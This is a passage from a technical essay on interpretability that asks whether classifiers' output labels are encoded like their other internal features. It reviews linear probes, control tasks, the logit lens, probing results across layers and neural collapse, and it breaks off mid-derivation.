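# Whether a neural network's output labels are represented like its other internal features

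## What it means for a label to be represented like other features

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and outputs one name from a fixed list. Suppose it answers "dog" to a picture of a terrier on a lawn. Some of its internal activity varies with the amount of fur in the picture, some with the direction the animal faces, and some with whether the background is grass or carpet. The network learns these features because they help it reach the right name, whereas it is trained explicitly to output "dog". The question is whether it still encodes "dog" in the same way as fur, pose and background, or in a way it uses for nothing else. The same question arises for a network that answers yes or no, and for a chatbot that refuses a request. It matters in practice because someone who finds "dog" inside a network may have found either something the network worked out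 about the picture or just the answer it is about to give.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how the classifier InceptionV1 builds its dog detectors. The network was trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes and 1,281,167 training images (Hugging Face, *Dataset Card for ImageNet*). It has one output unit for each class. Over three layers, it has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. It then merges them into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

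Whether a concept is a label depends on what the network was trained to output. ImageNet has no general "dog" class, but it has classes for about a hundred kinds of dog, such as the whippet, and the network has to tell them apart. So in InceptionV1 the general dog-head detector is an internal feature, while in a simple cat-or-dog classifier the same concept would be a label. *Curve Detectors*, an article on much simpler neurons in the same network, notes how surprising it is that meaningful detectors form at all, since training rewarded only correct classification.

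### From activations to an answer

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and outputs the results, which are called its activations. If a layer has 2,048 neurons, its activations for one photograph are a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a weighted combination of those neurons.

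Researchers usually take a feature to be a property that the network encodes along a direction in its activation space. For example, the further the activations extend along the fur direction, the more strongly fur is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activations as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is the strength of that feature in the given input. The strength of a feature like fur may be a very complicated function of the pixels, as long as the step from that strength to the activations is linear.

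The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last without insisting on it. In a cat-or-dog classifier, the label "dog" meets all three without any experiment, since it is a function of the picture, people understand it, and the classifier has an output neuron for it by design. Calling a label a feature is therefore almost uninformative, and the claim worth testing is that the network represents it like its other features.

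A layer can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. In their smallest demonstration, a network compresses five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the equations. The network computes h = Wx and reconstructs the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance. When the features are active most of the time, the network represents only the two most important ones, on perpendicular axes. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions now overlap, so one active feature looks like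 weak activity in its neighbors, but rare features are seldom active together and the ReLU removes some of the interference. Large layers can represent many more features this way, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition complicates comparing the label "dog" with an internal feature such as fur, because an ordinary feature may not have a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, but spreads the car feature in the next layer over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Labels may also get more space than other features, though this is only a guess. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, importance determines which features get space, and nothing matters more to a classifier's training loss than its labels. But Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what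 generalizes from their toy networks to real ones.

The final step of the network is the simplest. Each label k has a vector of readout weights, wₖ, and a constant, bₖ (its bias). The network multiplies the weights into the last hidden layer's activations, h, and adds the constant, which gives the label's score or logit, wₖ·h + bₖ. To get probabilities it exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, an operation called softmax. With two labels the total cancels out of the ratio, which leaves

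log-odds of label 1 over label 2 = (w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂).

Suppose h = (2, 1), the weight vectors are w₁ = (1, 0) for "dog" and w₂ = (0, 1) for "cat", and the biases are zero. The logits are then 2 and 1, so the log-odds of "dog" are 1 and its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Adding (1, 1) or (100, 100) to h raises both logits equally, so the probability doesn't change. Moving h in either direction along (1, −1) does change the probability, which is 0.95 at h = (3, 0) and 0.27 at h = (1, 2), where the network answers "cat".

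One direction in this layer therefore determines the label. The perpendicular direction has no effect on the label, so it can represent fur or grass instead. In general, at most K − 1 directions of the last hidden layer can affect the choice among K labels, so a classifier with 1,000 labels and 2,048 activations has at least 1,049 directions that cannot affect its answer.

It follows that the output label must be linearly readable in the last hidden layer of any network built this way, even one with random weights, whose labels are meaningless. Someone who finds a "dog direction" in the last hidden layer of a dog classifier may therefore have only rediscovered its final weight matrix, and the finding doesn't show whether the network represents "dog" the way it represents fur. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best-known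 mathematical arguments for features as directions in language models start from this softmax formula, so they cover only the final layer.

The formula also doesn't fully determine the geometry. The probabilities depend only on differences between readout weights, so adding the same vector to every label's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the angles between the "dog" weight vector and other vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the output also stays the same if one stretches or skews the activations and compensates in the weights. A statement such as "the label is perpendicular to fur" therefore needs a convention about which of these equivalent descriptions to use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in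 which representations they treat as equivalent.

### Three ways of looking inside

A linear probe has the same form as the readout, softmax(Wh + b), but a researcher can attach it to any layer and trains only W and b, leaving the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, give the example of a photograph that may contain a lion. Whether it does is at most one bit of information, and that bit is already in the raw file, since later layers can lose information about the picture but never add any. Yet a person reading the file as hexadecimal code would not spot the lion. A probe tests whether a single linear step can extract the information from a layer, which is a stronger and more useful claim than that the layer contains it. Alain and Bengio add that training pushes the last layer directly towards linear separability,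 while any separability in earlier layers is a by-product, so the lower layers are the more interesting ones to probe. Scoring a probe on examples it was not trained on matters because, with enough activations in a layer, a probe can fit almost anything, including random labels.

A probe shows that a property can be read from a network's activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the two. Researchers usually test for use with an intervention, in which they change the activations, run the remaining layers, and observe the output. Adding a direction to the activations to push the output a chosen way is called steering.

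The logit lens applies the network's readout weights somewhere other than the last layer. Applying them to an earlier layer's activations gives the scores the network would produce if it stopped there. Applying them to a feature's direction gives that feature's effect on each label's score. In the example above, the direction (1, −1) raises "dog" by 1 and lowers "cat" by 1, while (1, 1) raises both equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The method assumes that the earlier layer uses roughly the same coordinates as the last one. This is a reasonable starting assumption for most language models, because each layer adds its output to a running total with a fixed number of dimensions. Many image classifiers don't have this structure, so the method can't be applied to them without changes. For example, ResNet-50, one of the networks that Alain and Bengio probed, has 256 channels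 in its early blocks and 2,048 in its last ones, so the readout weights are the wrong size for the early activations.

### True category, training label and verdict

"The label" can mean the true category of what a photograph shows, the label attached to it in the training data, or the network's prediction. For a clear picture of a dog, all three are the same. If an annotator marked a wolf as "dog" and the network learned that error, the training label and the prediction are both wrong. If the network calls a correctly labeled husky in the snow a wolf, only the prediction is wrong. A photograph of a dog on a sofa has two true categories, but ImageNet gives it one label.

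The argument from the softmax formula applies only to the network's verdict. The training label can be read through the readout weights only to the extent that the network has fitted it, and the true category only to the extent that the labels were right and the network generalizes. Probing studies often don't separate the three, because they agree on nearly every input when the classifier is good. If a network is right on 950 of 1,000 correctly labeled test images, probes for the true category and the verdict have the same target on those 950, and only the other 50 can distinguish them. A researcher who wants to know which one a direction encodes has to deliberately collect inputs on which they differ.

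At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) as the possible next token. It has no separate list of categories, and *Deep Residual Output Layers for Neural Language Generation* (2019) treats the words of the vocabulary as the output labels. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, the probability of token y after context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the last hidden activation and γ(y) is the token's readout vector. The log-odds of "yes" over "no" are then (γ(yes) − γ(no))·λ(x), so the answer can be read linearly from λ(x), for the same reason as before.

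A classifier's "dog" unit is used only to mark a picture as belonging to the class "dog", whereas a language model's readout vector for "yes" is learned from every "yes" in the training text, most of which were not verdicts on anything. A word like "dog" can also appear in both the question and the answer, so a probe that fires on it may have picked up the question. Some verdicts have no single token. A refusal, for example, can open with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", and the researcher must decide what to count. Since a vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden layer is wide, a language model's labels cannot all have perpendicular directions and must overlap, as the five features do in the pentagon. Finally, a language model may give a verdict that differs from its own judgment, meaning the assessment that a researcher can read from its internal state.

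### Five questions in place of one

The question "Is the label represented like other features?" is too vague to answer. Lee and colleagues argue that evidence can count against a claim about linear representation only if the claim specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the evaluation data. Their definition also requires an error tolerance and a statement of whether the claim concerns how a representation forms or how the network uses it. Once these are specified, the original question can be divided into five, each with its own kind of test.

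1. At what depth does the label become readable? If a probe can pick up "dog" at about the depth where it picks up other properties of similar difficulty, the label looks ordinary. If "dog" turns up only in the last layer or two, it looks like something the network assembles for output.
2. How much of the layer's activity does it take up, and in what shape? A feature may vary along a line. It may also take some other form, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week, according to studies that Lee and colleagues collect. Labels are known for a shape of their own, the tight clusters of neural collapse.
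3. Does it appear without training on it? Curves and dog heads do. A label that shows up just as clearly in a network trained on something else owes little to having been a label.
4. Does changing it change the output? In the last hidden layer it must, by the formula. Earlier on it is an open question, and the same test applies to fur, because adding fur may push the network towards "dog" too.
5. Does a decomposition find it as a unit of the same kind? A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. "Dog" might come out as one entry beside fur, or as several entries, or as one that mainly pushes the output and detects little.

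The answers to these questions may differ. "Dog" could emerge at the same depth as fur and still take up ten times as much of the last layer. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises the possibility that a single layer contains features of the input, of intermediate processing and of the output. A probe for the label might then detect an input feature that only roughly tracks the output, in which case the first and fourth questions would have different answers.

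### Choosing features to compare against

All five questions involve a comparison, and a careless choice of comparison feature can produce almost any result. If a researcher finds that "dog" accounts for ten times as much of the last layer's activity as some other property, the difference alone doesn't show that being a label is the cause.

Two labels that a network predicts equally well can account for very different shares of the variance in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on strings of 32 binary inputs to report two properties at once. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each property was a label with its own output, and the network got both right on every held-out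 example. The researchers then predicted the activations from each property's value and measured the share of total variance this explained. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one around 5%.

Difficulty was only one of the causes. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the network the hard property first, the gap narrowed, though the easy property still dominated. Properties present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, properties with many possible values (such as which noun is the subject) took up more variance than properties with two (such as whether the subject is singular or plural). Architecture also mattered. In two kinds of image network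 trained to report color, texture and shape, color took up the most variance in one and shape in the other, although color was the easiest for both to learn. So no standard correction can be applied afterwards, and the matching has to be done in advance.

Part of the frequency effect follows from how variance is calculated. If a property is present in a fraction p of the examples and shifts the activations by a fixed amount whenever it is present, the variance it contributes is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a property present in half the examples, 0.09 for one present in a tenth, and about 0.001 for one present in a thousandth, such as a single ImageNet class. If "outdoors" applied to half the images and shifted the activations as far as a single class did, it would contribute about 250 times as much variance.

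Good comparison features for "dog" therefore appear in the test images about as often as dogs do, take the same number of values, and are about as hard to learn. Difficulty is harder to measure than the other two. Lampinen and colleagues mention several indicators, including how many training steps and how much data a network needs before it gets the property right. Another quick check is to probe an untrained network. A probe could already read their easy property there with at least 98% accuracy, so finding it after training would have been little evidence of what the network had learned.

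Matching labels with features of similar difficulty matters for interventions too, because difficulty affects how far one has to steer before the answer changes, regardless of any special status a label may have. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference in activations between examples with a property and examples without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could flip every answer about the easy property without affecting answers about the hard one, and the reverse also worked unless the push was extremely large. The hard property needed a much smaller push.

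Their properties were also statistically independent, which they could arrange because they generated the data themselves. Fur and dogs are correlated, so a fur probe trained on ordinary photographs will partly detect dogs. The test images need to include enough cats, bears and hairless dogs to distinguish the two. The definition of the comparison feature can also mislead. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the first pair would have concluded that the network encodes the board badly, and any label would have seemed unusually well encoded by comparison.

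The closest match for a label is the same concept in a network that never had to output it. Suppose one network learns to classify photographs as cat or dog, and another learns to classify the same photographs by breed. "Dog" is equally frequent and about equally hard to recognize visually for both networks, but it is a label only in the first.

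## Testing when the label becomes readable, layer by layer

To find the depth at which "dog" becomes readable, a researcher freezes the network, runs several thousand pictures through it and stores every layer's activations. For each layer, they train one linear probe for the label and one for each comparison feature on the same pictures, then score all the probes on held-out pictures. Plotting score against depth gives one curve per property. An ordinary label's curve rises together with those of well-matched features, rather than staying flat until the last layer or two.

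The method takes little compute. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but once they had saved the activations to disk, they could feed 6,000 a second to the probes. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

Raw accuracies for different properties don't belong on the same axis, because a random guess is right 0.1% of the time among 1,000 labels and 50% of the time for a yes/no feature. One remedy is to rescale each curve so that 0 is chance and 1 is the best score the property reaches at any layer. Probes on larger layers also have an advantage because they have more activations to work with. Two checks are worth running every time. A probe for the verdict on the last hidden layer should score almost perfectly, because the readout weights themselves are a solution. If it doesn't, something is wrong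 with the probe's training. Running the same probes on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of each curve comes from the architecture alone.

### The original experiment

Alain and Bengio began with a small network for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, a probe had an error of 8% on the raw pixels and 2% after the network's random layers. Most of the improvement came from the first ReLU. So when a probe reads the digit from a hidden layer with 98% accuracy, that is not evidence that training put the label there.

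They then probed a trained ResNet-50 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The probes' error was 99% on the input, 76% after seven of the network's sixteen blocks, 51% after thirteen and 31% after the last. It fell at every block except one, where it rose by one percentage point. The probes did not pass half of the final 69% accuracy until the eleventh block. Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, showed the same steady improvement.

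Part of this rise may come from the size of the layers. To keep the ResNet-50 probes manageable, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the image into a single number. That leaves three numbers for the input (one per color channel), 256 for the first block and 2,048 for each of the last three. But the error fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024 channels, so size can't be the whole explanation.

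Alain and Bengio note that probes could target any other factor, but they fitted theirs only to the classes, so the experiment has no curves for other properties to compare with. The label becomes readable gradually over sixteen blocks, which suggests that the network doesn't produce it only at the end. But one curve can't show whether the label becomes readable later than an equally difficult property. Later researchers added curves for other properties, controls for what the probe itself can learn, and interventions to test whether the network uses what the probe finds.

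### Properties the label does not need

An object's position can become easier to read in a classifier's later layers, even though its labels don't depend on position. Neuroscientists studied this with 5,760 images, made by placing 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories (such as boats, chairs and faces) at random positions, sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds. They first recorded from the visual system of macaques. Position, size and pose were all easier to read in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of that system, than in earlier areas. They then probed a network trained only to categorize objects and found the same pattern. Its top hidden layer gave the best score on every property they tested, including category and position.

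*Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* reports a later version of this experiment that compared monkeys trained to recognize objects with untrained ones. An object's vertical position was 20.5% more readable in the trained group.

*Prune and distill* (2022) followed information through VGG-16, an older image classifier, and concluded that low- and middle-level image information gives way to category information with depth. The category curve therefore looks ordinary beside the curve for an object's position, which also rises towards the top, but special beside the curve for a low-level image property, which it crosses. Shape is harder to compare with category because it largely determines category in ordinary photographs. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional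 Neural Networks*, used images in which the two vary separately. They still found category information independent of shape, and it peaked at the final fully connected layer in every network they tested.

The equivalent experiment with language went further by making the extra property useless during training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the label. They then tested whether a probe could tell past tense from present. In their simplest network, which adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% after training on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Probes for whether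 the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results. Across all the networks trained this way, the probes scored between 72% and 83%, where chance is 50%.

Most of that information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the simplest network's tense score dropped from 84% to 60%. So when a probe finds a property the task doesn't need, training on the labels may have contributed little to it. The remaining 10 points above chance still suggest that networks pick up some properties incidentally. But their probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, so these scores don't show that tense was linearly readable.

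The fullest set of curves for a label and other properties comes from particle physics. A jet is a spray of particles from a collision, and physicists want to know which jets came from a top quark and which from lighter quarks or gluons. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 200,000 simulated jets to tell the two kinds apart. It has four layers that process the particles, then two "class" blocks that gather the result for the readout. They probed every stage for the label and for quantities that physicists normally calculate by hand, including the jet's mass and measures of how many dense cores, or prongs, it has. A top quark's jet typically has three prongs, two of which come from a W boson produced in the decay.

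The label scores in the table are AUC, the chance that a random top jet scores higher than a random background jet (guessing would give 0.5). The other scores are R², the share of a quantity's variance that the probe predicts.

| Stage | Label, trained probe (AUC) | Label, logit lens (AUC) | Jet mass (R²) | Two-prong measure C₂ (R²) | Three-prong measure N₃ (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle embedding | 0.918 | 0.575 | 0.862 | 0.670 | 0.374 |
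| Layer 1 | 0.971 | 0.366 | 0.969 | 0.915 | 0.756 |
| Layer 2 | 0.974 | 0.541 | 0.972 | 0.930 | 0.804 |
| Layer 3 | 0.976 | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.790 |
| Layer 4 | 0.977 | 0.111 | 0.971 | 0.945 | 0.761 |
| Class block 1 | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| Class block 2 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.751 |

This label becomes readable at a typical depth. Both the label and jet mass are almost as readable after the first layer as they ever get. The three-prong measure, which in principle is the right one for recognizing a top quark, peaks a layer later and never becomes as readable as the two-prong measure. AUC and R² are different scales, so the table can be used to compare when each curve levels off but not how high it gets. Rai and Ganguly also report an R² of 0.868 for the label at the embedding, but the small error this implies on a balanced yes/no target is hard to reconcile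 with an AUC of 0.918.

The logit lens AUC of 0.111 at layer 4 means that the readout weights put 89% of pairs in the wrong order. The label is therefore already present at that layer, but it points roughly the wrong way for those weights. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the class block mainly rotates an existing signal into the coordinates that the readout uses. Without the probe results, the logit lens column could be misread as showing that the network has no usable label until the first class block produces it in one step. A claim that a label appears late therefore needs evidence from a trained probe as well as the logit lens.

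Physicists use the comparison features to identify top quarks, so these features are not independent of the label. A probe for mass may therefore score higher partly by reading the label. Fitting the probe on top jets alone, where the label is constant, would remove that advantage. Rai and Ganguly controlled for mass in a similar way. They removed the part of two other measures that mass predicts, and the probes could still read the remainder, with peak R² of 0.81 and 0.53. In *End-to-End Neural Networks for Top Quark Tagging Contain Hidden Representations*, Crovella, Gleyzer and colleagues also found that jet mass was linearly readable in a different type of network trained on the same decision, although that network had never received mass as an input or a target.

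### Telling the true category from the verdict

Only the inputs a network gets wrong can show whether a probe reads the true category or the network's output label. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier is right on 9,000 of 10,000 pictures. A probe that reads only the output label still scores 90% overall when tested against the true category, but it scores zero on the 1,000 pictures the classifier gets wrong. A probe that reads only the true category scores 100% on those 1,000.

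Real probes fall in between. Suppose a network sorts 10,000 pictures into two categories and gets 9,000 right. A probe matches the true category on 8,900 of those and on 400 of the 1,000 that the network gets wrong, so its overall accuracy is 93%. On the other 600 the probe is also wrong, and with only two labels it must match the network's verdict. It therefore agrees with the verdict on 8,900 + 600 pictures, or 95%. Because the probe matches the verdict more often than the truth, its 93% accuracy alone doesn't show that the layer holds a better answer than the one the network gives.

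The 400 errors on which the probe matches the truth could mean that the layer also encodes the true category, or only that the probe is unreliable near the decision boundary. The probe contradicts the verdict on 1.1% of the pictures the network got right, so if it slipped at random, it would match the truth on only about 11 errors. But networks tend to make mistakes on difficult pictures, where the two logits are close and a slightly misaligned probe can easily land on the other side. The fair comparison is therefore with pictures that the network got right by an equally narrow margin. If the probe contradicts the verdict on 40% of those too, the 400 are just noise near the boundary. If it contradicts the verdict on only 5% of them, the layer holds information about the true category that doesn't reach the output.

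A balanced test set of 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers also helps, because a probe that reads only the network's verdict scores 50% on it instead of 90%. The training data needs to be balanced too, because a probe trained on all 10,000 pictures can reach 90% without learning anything from the errors. If half of the errors go to training, 500 remain for testing, and a score near 50% on them has a standard error of about 2 points. For a network that is 99% accurate, only 50 would remain and the standard error would be 7 points, so more accurate classifiers are harder to test this way. With a language model, researchers can also create cases where the answer differs from the truth by instructing the model to answer wrongly.

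### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe's high score may reflect what the probe learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. Their probes had to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have encoded these random tags, so a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

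A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its slightly better accuracy is very weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% and left the real one almost unchanged. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help.

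Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order, which matters for any plot against depth. Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but the second layer has higher selectivity (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to access in the first layer, which helps a probe memorize.

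A control only works if the probe can use the same shortcut on it as on the real task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that recommends the method, describes it as assigning random labels to inputs. But if every picture gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on held-out pictures, so the control score is uninformative. For an ImageNet classifier, the counterpart of a word is a class. Suppose a researcher marks "has fur" class by class, so that all whippets count as furry. A probe could then score well by recognizing whippets, even if the network has no direction for fur. The matching control randomly assigns yes or no to each of the 1,000 classes. If a probe can predict those random assignments nearly as well as "has fur", the fur curve actually measures how readable the class label is at each layer.

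*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

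*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but argues that Hewitt and Liang's control does not resemble language. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control each word always has the same label, so the best possible probe just memorizes the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This gives a worse score to a probe that has to do much of the computation itself, without requiring a control task or much tuning.

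### When the network ignores what the probe reads

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and keeps a vector, or token, for each one. It usually has an extra class token, from which many versions read the answer. An informal *Lab Note* reports probes on the class tokens of five pretrained models. The ImageNet label became gradually more readable from the early layers upward, in curves much like Alain and Bengio's. In a second experiment, the author shuffled the class tokens within batches of 128 pictures at a chosen layer, so that nearly every picture continued through the network with another picture's token. Final accuracy barely changed unless the shuffling was done in the last layers.

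This is stronger evidence than deleting the token would be, because a shuffled token would usually give a wrong label to any later layer that relied on it. The author concludes that the network doesn't use the early label information and builds its answer from the patch tokens instead. Of the five models, CLIP doesn't read its answer from the class token at all in this setup, and two others read theirs from additional tokens as well as the class token. When the author switched off the additional tokens in those two, shuffling at the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, as expected. The result covers only the class token. The network may still use the label information in the patch tokens at the same depths, which the shuffling wouldn't reveal.

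A readable feature can also contribute to a network's answer without being necessary for it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied the small language model GPT-2 on sentences where it has to supply the right one of two names. He found internal features that respond strongly to one particular name. Removing one such feature lowered that name's score by 0.7 logits, compared with the right name's usual lead of 3.7. After he removed fifteen of them at once, the model still scored the right name higher on 98% of the prompts.

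### When a linear probe misses the feature

The opposite error is to conclude that information is absent because a probe fails to find it. A small text classifier, made as an interpretability puzzle, has eight yes/no outputs, including whether a text mentions food and whether it mentions a country, each more than 95% accurate. In one hidden layer with 64 activations, linear probes recovered seven of the eight with an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe's AUC was 0.487, no better than chance, but a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.987.

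The network stores "country" along almost the same direction as "food". If the activations lie far out on one side, the text mentions food, and if they lie far out on the other, it doesn't. If they lie close to the middle, the text mentions a country. The linear probe fails because no single cut along that line can separate the middle from both ends. The squared position along the food direction alone predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

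"Country" is a label in this network, so by the softmax argument (which also holds for separate yes/no outputs) it must be linearly readable in the last hidden layer. A plot of linear probes would therefore show it at chance in this earlier layer and near-perfect at the end. A label that the network assembles only for output would give the same plot, but here the information was already present in the earlier layer. A late jump in a label's linear-probe curve needs to be checked against a nonlinear probe's curve, and the nonlinear probe needs a control task because it can learn more by itself. Someone built this network as a puzzle, so it shows that nonlinear encodings like this are possible but not that they are common. The person who solved the puzzle deliberately produced another by training a new network with a penalty whenever a linear classifier could find "country". The new network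 had a linear AUC of 0.52 and a nonlinear AUC of 0.97.

### What the curves can settle

Layer-by-layer probing directly answers the first of the five questions, about depth, but only for encodings the probe can detect. In the jet classifier, the label becomes readable no later than ordinary features do. The evidence for ImageNet classifiers is less complete, because there are no matched curves for ordinary features to compare with the label's gradual rise in readability in ResNet-50.

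Accuracy is almost no help in answering the second question, how much of a layer's activity the label takes up. Lampinen and colleagues found that two properties a network predicts equally well can differ tenfold in the variance they account for. A perfect score is also possible whether the activity forms two tight clusters or two loose ones with a gap between them.

Running probes on several networks can help answer the third question, whether the label appears without training on it. The untrained MNIST network and the random word vectors of Ravichander and colleagues are both examples, and the natural next step is to probe a network trained on the same pictures without labels. The fourth question, whether changing the label's encoding changes the output, requires an intervention. Probe curves can suggest where to intervene, but the class tokens show that a label can be easy to read where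 the network makes little use of it.

The fifth question is whether the label is a single feature of the same kind as the network's others. A linear probe can't answer this, because it can add up several features and still return one direction. A "dog" probe in a middle layer might be reading a single dog feature, or it might equally be adding up features for fur, a snout and floppy ears. Both would give the same point on the curve.

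## Measuring how the label shapes the last layers

A probe can show that a layer encodes "dog", but not how much of the layer's activity "dog" takes up. In the last hidden layer of a classifier it can eventually take up almost all of it, which is the strongest evidence that labels are special. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven standard datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, using three families of architecture (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). They kept going for 300 or 350 epochs, or passes through the training data, long after the networks had practically stopped making mistakes on it. During this late phase the last hidden layer settled into a simple geometric pattern, which they called neural collapse. It has four properties:

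1. **NC1, variability collapse.** The activations of all training images with the same label converge on one point, their class mean.
2. **NC2, a symmetric arrangement.** Measured from their common center, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between every pair, and lie as far apart as those conditions allow. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.
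3. **NC3, self-duality.** Each label's readout weights point in the same direction as its class mean.
4. **NC4, nearest class mean.** The network gives each image the label whose class mean is closest to the image's activations.

Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two of these four findings imply the other two, as long as the readout weights are optimal for the activations. If the activations for all dog examples sit at one point, and the points for the different classes form a simplex, then by symmetry the best weight vector for "dog" points directly at the dog activations.

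### How to measure the collapse

The usual measure of the first property is

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of labels (K in the softmax formula). To get Σ_W, one subtracts from each image's activations the mean of its class and takes the covariance matrix of what remains. It describes how much the activations vary, in each direction, among images with the same label. Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the class means around their common center, so it describes how far apart the labels are in each direction.

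The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse. It is needed because C class means can differ in at most C − 1 directions, and a matrix with no spread in some directions has no ordinary inverse. The pseudo-inverse divides by the spread where there is some and gives zero elsewhere. The trace, Tr, sums the diagonal of the product. The result is the ratio of within-label to between-label variance, summed over the directions that separate the labels and divided by C. In the networks of Papyan and colleagues, this value fell throughout training, even well after the training error had reached zero.

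Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations average (−1, 0) for cats and (1, 0) for dogs. Within each label, the variance is 0.04 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The between-label variance is 1, all of it along the first axis. The pseudo-inverse of the between-label covariance is therefore zero along the second axis, so NC1 excludes the variance there and equals ½ × 0.04/1 = 0.02, which would suggest almost complete collapse. But the variance along the second axis, which might encode grass, is four times the between-label variance, and the label accounts for only 1/(1 + 0.04 + 4), or about 20%, of the total.

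Variability collapse is a stricter condition than this measure tests, because it requires all of Σ_W to shrink to zero. Checking whether the layer still represents grass therefore also requires the label's share of the total variance, Tr(Σ_B)/Tr(Σ_B + Σ_W).

### The angles between class means

In a simplex, the cosine between any two centered class means is −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of labels. With two labels, the cosine is −1 and the means point in opposite directions. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. The cosine is −0.11 with ten labels and −0.001 with 1,000, which makes the means almost perpendicular.

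The average cosine can't be used to test for this arrangement. Centered class means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. If they all have length r, expanding that square gives

0 = C r² + C(C − 1) r² × (average cosine),

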